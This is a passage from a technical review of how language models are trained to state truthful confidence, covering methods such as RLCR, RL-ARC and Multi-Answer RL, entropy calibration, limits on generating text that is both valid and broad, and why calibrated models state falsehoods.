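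Training for accuracy and training for truthful confidence can conflict over the direction of each training step. RLCR's expected reward is p² − (c − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and c is the stated confidence, so the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states that probability as its confidence. Interference between the two goals within a shared network can therefore slow training without forcing a permanent choice between them.

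Studies differ on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that it led to slightly higher accuracy than correctness-only training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that it led to lower accuracy on mathematics, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points for a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning.

Some of the newer rewards are not proper scores. Tan and colleagues point out that this is true of DCPO's calibration reward, which uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and the target averages that rate with each response's own correctness (1 or 0). The target is then 85% for correct responses and 35% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell whether its response is correct minimises the average absolute gap by always stating 85%.

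RL-ARC has the model state a second confidence, in its reasoning, and adds two penalties to the RLCR reward. For a correct answer, the model loses λ times the squared gap between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it loses λ times the square of the reasoning confidence. Choosing the best reasoning confidence and then the best answer confidence gives

c = p / [1 + λp(1 − p)],

so at λ = 1 an answer with a 70% chance gets a stated confidence of 58%. Either penalty alone would leave c = p as the optimum, because the model could avoid it entirely by adjusting the reasoning confidence.

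On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 with RL-ARC, compared with 0.20 with RLCR, and RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy. Understating confidence may help there by offsetting overconfidence, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty on wrong answers gave a lower ECE of 0.15 when Lee and Lee used it alone.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools, raises a different concern about the RLCR reward. Correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when stated with zero confidence. The paper's alternative reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, and weights the confidence term separately in each case. If those terms are squared errors, the weights must be equal for the confidence to stay truthful. If the weight for wrong answers were doubled, a model with a 50% chance of being correct would maximize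 its expected reward by stating 33%.

### Listing several answers at once

A model can also show its alternatives in a single response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list K different answers, each with its own confidence. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, rewards the number of correct answers in the list and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences. An answer with truthful confidence contributes

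p − p(1 − p)/K,

which rises with p, so the best list contains the K likeliest answers with their true chances. In the example with three answers, the model would list all of them with 60%, 30% and 10%. Independent samples trained on pass@k, by contrast, have probabilities that depend on k.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers and compared it with three separate samples from a model trained to give one. They tested both on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that each have several accepted diagnoses. Without a confidence reward, training the model to list answers raised coverage, a measure of how many of the answers were correct, from 0.62 to 0.79, but lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 0.50 to 0.42. With the confidence reward, coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.77 and top-answer accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43. Part of that fall may occur because the reward ignores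 the order of the list, so the model has no reason to put its best answer first.

Top-answer accuracy rose on the other two tasks. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the confidence reward raised coverage from 0.22 to 0.27 and top-answer accuracy from 0.17 to 0.19. On short programming problems, the average number of correct programs per set rose from 0.89 to 1.38, and top-answer accuracy from 0.27 to 0.48. Lists also took fewer tokens to produce than separate samples. On DDXPlus, without confidence training, a list averaged 677 tokens, compared with 1,191 for three separate samples.

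The calibration results were less uniform. The table gives the ECE of the top answer.

| Task | One answer, correctness only | One answer, confidence reward | List, correctness only | List, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

On HotpotQA, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the correct answer. Truthful confidences would usually have left most of the probability for answers not on the list. Puri and colleagues report that exploration during training didn't change this tendency, which resembles the problem Wang and colleagues found with single confidence numbers.

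On DDXPlus, a diagnosis counts as correct if it is on the case's list of plausible conditions. Despite the very low ECE, a stated confidence of 70% can therefore be far higher than the chance that the patient has the condition.

### Confidence that disagrees with the samples

When a diversity bonus is in use, a separate confidence number shouldn't match how often the model gives the answer, so a mismatch is not a reason to object to one. At τ = 0.3 in the earlier example, the model gives the three answers 58%, 24% and 18% of the time. Stating those percentages as confidence would report the effect of the bonus instead of each answer's chance of being right. This limits a method suggested by *SelfReflect* (2025), which tested whether 20 models could summarise their own answer distributions in words. It found that drawing explicit samples can give an honest picture of such a distribution. If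 a bonus has changed the distribution, an honest summary of the samples will reflect that change.

Confidence numbers that contradict each other are a real fault. In Matta and colleagues' tests, the stated confidences in rival answers added up to far more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B's total confidence in competing answers often exceeded 1 and tended to be higher on questions it got wrong. Training with RLCR reduces the problem. Damani and colleagues found that it brought totals close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks, the totals still exceeded 1, but by much less than after ordinary training.

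A model's stated confidence can also help combine its varied answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate, on average across seven datasets, than an unweighted majority vote or choosing the answer with the highest confidence.

### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

Confidence training transfers only partly to new tasks. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other tasks, which is too high for someone who needs to rely on the model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues found that even in mathematics, a familiar subject, an RLCR model's accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier and a harder test, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

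RLCR still transferred better than the alternatives Damani and colleagues tried. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the HotpotQA model's answers were correct, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. Testing on a single new task can also give a misleading result. On a common-sense test where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it nearly always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%.

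### What the number expresses

Another objection is that a model's stated confidence may not reflect its internal uncertainty. In models without special confidence training, the stated number often seems to reflect commitment to an answer more than evidence that the answer is right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that models rated a correct answer only 5.6 percentage points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Models that had answered wrongly rated their own answer about as highly as the correct one.

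*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a particular circuit in the network. When researchers replaced a small Qwen model's wrong answer with another equally plausible wrong answer, the model's confidence dropped. The study concludes that the circuit expresses confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence is an evaluation of the answer or only reflects how fluently the model generated it. According to the survey in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), recent work found that networks compute confidence while generating an answer, store it near the answer and retrieve it when asked. The stored signal predicts the stated number better than token probabilities alone, which suggests that the number reflects more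 than fluency. The survey attributes poor stated confidence to networks failing to transmit information they already have.

A proper score can train a network to use that information, though it doesn't require the number to express a belief. To test whether RLCR's written analysis contains useful information, Damani and colleagues removed the confidence number from the model's text and trained classifiers to predict correctness from the rest. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with RLCR's text than with text from the model trained only for correctness. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with both, so it could apparently find the signs of error in the solution itself. The analysis made those signs easier for the smaller classifiers to find, but this doesn't establish that the model used them to choose its confidence number.

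## Must a model give up diversity to stay accurate and calibrated?

A model that had learned the exact distribution of accurate human text would be accurate, calibrated and as varied as people's writing. The conflict between these goals arises because a finite training set leaves part of that distribution unlearned. Several theorems describe what a model must then give up, but they define accuracy, calibration and diversity differently.

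### Entropy calibration

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies whether the entropy of a model's own text equals its log loss on human text. Suppose people continue a sentence one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 70% and 30% has an entropy and a log loss of 0.61. A model that assigns them 90% and 10% is overconfident, because its entropy is 0.33 but its log loss is 0.76.

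Entropy calibration is a weaker requirement than honesty. A model that reports 50/50 has an entropy and a log loss of 0.69, so it is entropy-calibrated even if it has learned nothing about the sentence.

Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text, because a model can only achieve a low loss by giving reasonable probability to everything people write. Log loss is a strictly proper score, so when they report that a method reduces diversity, it has made the model's probabilities less accurate, which a fall in entropy alone would not show.

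### How errors accumulate in long texts

During training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it generates, it continues its own text, so an odd token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Cao and colleagues cite a bound by Braverman and colleagues (2020) that allows the gap between entropy and log loss at token t to grow in proportion to √t.

To predict whether more data would help, they analyse a simplified model trained on m tokens. These are drawn from a distribution in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^a. The model writes normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training. It then samples from a high-entropy distribution that represents incoherent text. If the chance of producing such a token is 0.1% at each step, 63% of texts become incoherent within 1,000 tokens.

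For large m, this chance is proportional to m^(1/a − 1). Ten times as much data cuts it by 54% at a = 1.5, but by only 21% at a = 1.11, because new rare words keep appearing as the sample of text grows.

Cao and colleagues then measured the gap between entropy and log loss in pretrained models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages from each of three datasets, writing up to 1,024 tokens for each passage. In the table, an exponent of −0.10 means that the gap shrinks in proportion to size^(−0.10). The prediction assumes that data and model size grow together.

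| Text | a | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programs | 1.50 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a passage to the end, while the entropy of generated text kept rising. Larger models drifted almost as fast as smaller ones on Wikipedia and stories. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. The match with the theory is encouraging but rests on only three datasets. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is impossible when a is 1 or less, as it was for Wikipedia.

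Developers usually control the drift by lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens, which also removes some words that people use. In these experiments, lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced entropy but raised the log loss. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised the log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. This explains how chat models can write long, coherent texts even though their pretrained versions drift.

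### Calibrating entropy without losing coverage

Temperature can correct the entropy without raising the log loss if it applies to whole texts. Let q be proportional to p̂^(1/T), where p̂ is the model's distribution over texts and T is the temperature that minimizes q's log loss on human text. At that T, the average of ln p̂ is the same over human text as over text sampled from q, since otherwise a small change in T would lower the loss. The average of ln q is then also the same over both, so q's entropy equals its log loss. The loss can't be higher than before, because T = 1 was one of the choices.

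The obstacle is the sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues replace it with a prediction of future entropy, meaning how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each candidate token. If a token has probability p̂ and future entropy F, its new weight is

p̂^(1+w) e^(−wF),

where w sets the strength of the correction. A positive w favours likely tokens and penalises those that lead to uncertain continuations.

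The model in the earlier example begins with answer A 60% of the time, followed by its only continuation, and with answer B 40% of the time, followed by one of four equally likely continuations. At w = 1, A's weight is 0.6² = 0.36. B's future entropy is ln 4, so its weight is 0.4²/4 = 0.04, and A's share is 90%. A whole-text temperature of 0.5 gives the same share. When the continuations are not equally likely, the method only approximates a whole-text temperature.

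The algorithm works backwards from the last token. At each position it chooses the w that minimises the log loss, then trains predictors of the entropy from that position onwards, which it uses one position earlier. Cao and colleagues prove that if the predictors have an average error of δ, the final gap between entropy and log loss is at most about 2δ per token, plus a term for imperfect optimisation. The log loss is no higher than the original model's.

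The proof assumes that some efficient procedure can learn to predict future entropy accurately on new text. Cao and colleagues consider this plausible for neural networks but did not test it. The algorithm also needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token. With 1,000 positions and 100,000 tokens, that makes 100 million predictors, each trained on many sampled continuations. The result shows that calibrating entropy doesn't have to reduce coverage of human text, but the algorithm isn't practical.

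### Can a generator be both valid and complete?

Another line of theory ignores probabilities and studies which texts a model can produce. A "language" here is an infinite set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements. The learner is given a list of candidate languages and valid examples from the target language, but isn't told which language is the target. It must eventually produce only new strings from the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced this problem in 2024 and proved that a learner can succeed for every countable list of languages. Their algorithm succeeds by restricting its output to smaller and smaller parts of the target, so they asked whether this loss of breadth was necessary.

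Full breadth and valid output are each easy to achieve alone. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) notes that a generator that can produce every string has full breadth, and one that only repeats its training examples avoids invalid output. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that for most collections of languages, no generator in a very broad class can achieve both, however much data it is trained on. The class includes every model that writes one token at a time.

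For example, suppose the target is either the set of all integers or the set of all integers up to some unknown limit. A learner has seen many numbers, none larger than 50. If there is no limit, a complete generator has to start producing numbers above 50. But the same examples are consistent with a limit of 50, which would make those numbers invalid. If the learner then sees 51, the same problem arises with a limit of 51.

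The proof uses a valid and complete generator to identify the target. Suppose the generator's possible outputs, together with the training examples, eventually match the target exactly. A learner can then check which of the first n strings the generator could produce and choose the first language on its list that agrees on all n. Every wrong language differs from the target on some string, so a large enough n rules out all those listed before the target. But Gold and Angluin had proved decades earlier that, for most collections, no learner can identify the target from valid examples alone. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that drawing the examples at random doesn't make identification possible.

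Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently proved a similar result under a weaker requirement. Their generator may make finitely many mistakes after its input stops, and its training examples and earlier outputs count towards coverage. For some collections of languages, no generator can meet even this requirement. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), a follow-up to the work of Kalavasis and colleagues, identifies exactly which collections allow each of several versions of breadth, for any kind of generator.

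Partial coverage is easier to achieve. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, rank the strings of a language and measure what share of the top n the generator produces as n grows. A generator that eventually produces only valid strings can guarantee half. It can't guarantee more because it gets no credit for strings that have already appeared as examples, and an adversary can reveal strings as fast as the generator produces them. If the generator produces nine strings for each example, the guarantee rises to 90%.

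A model can cover a good share of the target overall and still leave large gaps, such as a whole topic that it never writes about. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some collections, every generator that eventually produces only valid output leaves arbitrarily large regions of the target almost empty. Tolerating errors doesn't always help, since *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a collection for which no amount of invalid output increases breadth.

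The barrier disappears if the learner also sees strings labelled as invalid. It can then choose the first language on its list that fits all the labels, and every wrong language before the target eventually contradicts one. In the example with integers, labelling 51 as invalid shows that there is a limit. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback after pretraining. The theorem shows that such feedback contains enough information, but a training objective must still use it. Rewards for correct answers also identify wrong outputs, yet they often reduce variety among the right ones.

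These theorems apply to real models only loosely. Ordinary language models give every string some probability, so by the strict definitions they have full breadth and are never valid, even if only one output in a billion is invalid. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) moves towards a graded account by treating coverage as recall and validity as a form of precision. The theorems also don't address whether probabilities are honest, because a generator has breadth if it gives each valid string any positive probability, however inaccurate.

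### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider how often a model's statements are false. They study arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They call a model calibrated if, on average, the statements it makes with a given probability appear in real text with that probability.

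Suppose 20% of the lunch facts in the training text appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate implies that about 20% of the lunch facts in further text will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so if there are 1,000 false statements for every true one, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

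With probability at least 99%, the share of false statements is at least

M − miscalibration − 300R − 7/√n,

where M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, R is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of training documents. For M = 0.2, R = 10⁻⁶ and a million documents, a perfectly calibrated model states falsehoods at least 19% of the time. To get below that floor, it has to accept at least one percentage point of miscalibration for each point of reduction.

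Kalai and Vempala construct a model that almost reaches the bound, which shows that the bound is nearly the best possible. The model divides a share M of its probability equally among statements that are not in its training data, and the rest equally among the facts that are. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most a share M of its statements are false.

The bound assumes that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the second assumption, the bound is uninformative once there are more training documents than unseen statements per true fact. The bound also sets no floor for arithmetic, which follows rules, or for facts that text repeats often, such as the titles of well-known books.

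Diversity matters here because a model can say something new only if it puts probability on unseen statements. If an entropy bonus moves another 10% of the probability to unseen statements about lunches, nearly all of that 10% goes to false statements too.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model can avoid these falsehoods by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". Pretraining on text that includes such replies doesn't remove the bound, because a calibrated model gives them only as often as they appear in its training text. Further training can make the model decline whenever it lacks the answer, which is why OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable.

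*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, concludes that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". "Calibrated" here means matching the frequencies of the pretraining text. If that text answers 80% of birthday questions and a model declines them all, the model's miscalibration by the paper's measure is 0.8, even if it knows none of the birthdays.

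Suppose a model knows half of the birthdays it is asked about and has no information about the rest, while human text always gives the correct date. The table compares four ways the model can respond when it doesn't know a birthday, assuming every date is equally likely.

| Response to an unknown birthday | Entropy equals log loss | Can give every true date | Share of all responses with a false date | Shows its uncertainty |
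|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | Yes | Yes | 49.9% | Only in repeated samples |
| The same date every time | No | No | 49.9% | No |
| "I don't know" | No | No | 0% | Yes |
| A random date, with 0.3% stated confidence | Yes, for the date | Yes | 49.9% | Yes |

Always giving the same date and always saying "I don't know" both remove all variety, but only the first hides the model's ignorance. Giving random dates satisfies both entropy calibration and full coverage, yet nearly half of all responses are false. The theorems therefore can't settle whether diversity makes a model less honest. Matching the text, covering what is valid and avoiding falsehoods are separate goals, and a model can meet any of them with or without telling the reader how sure it is.

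Whether a model declines to answer depends on how developers score it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. The model's choice shows only whether its confidence is above the threshold, so this score isn't strictly proper for the probability itself.

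They tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, this check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a ranking by accuracy would discourage developers from using it. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

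The check works only if a model's wrong answers vary. A model that still spreads its guesses over many dates will usually give two different dates and decline to answer, but a model that has collapsed onto a single wrong date will give that date twice, pass the check and state the falsehood.
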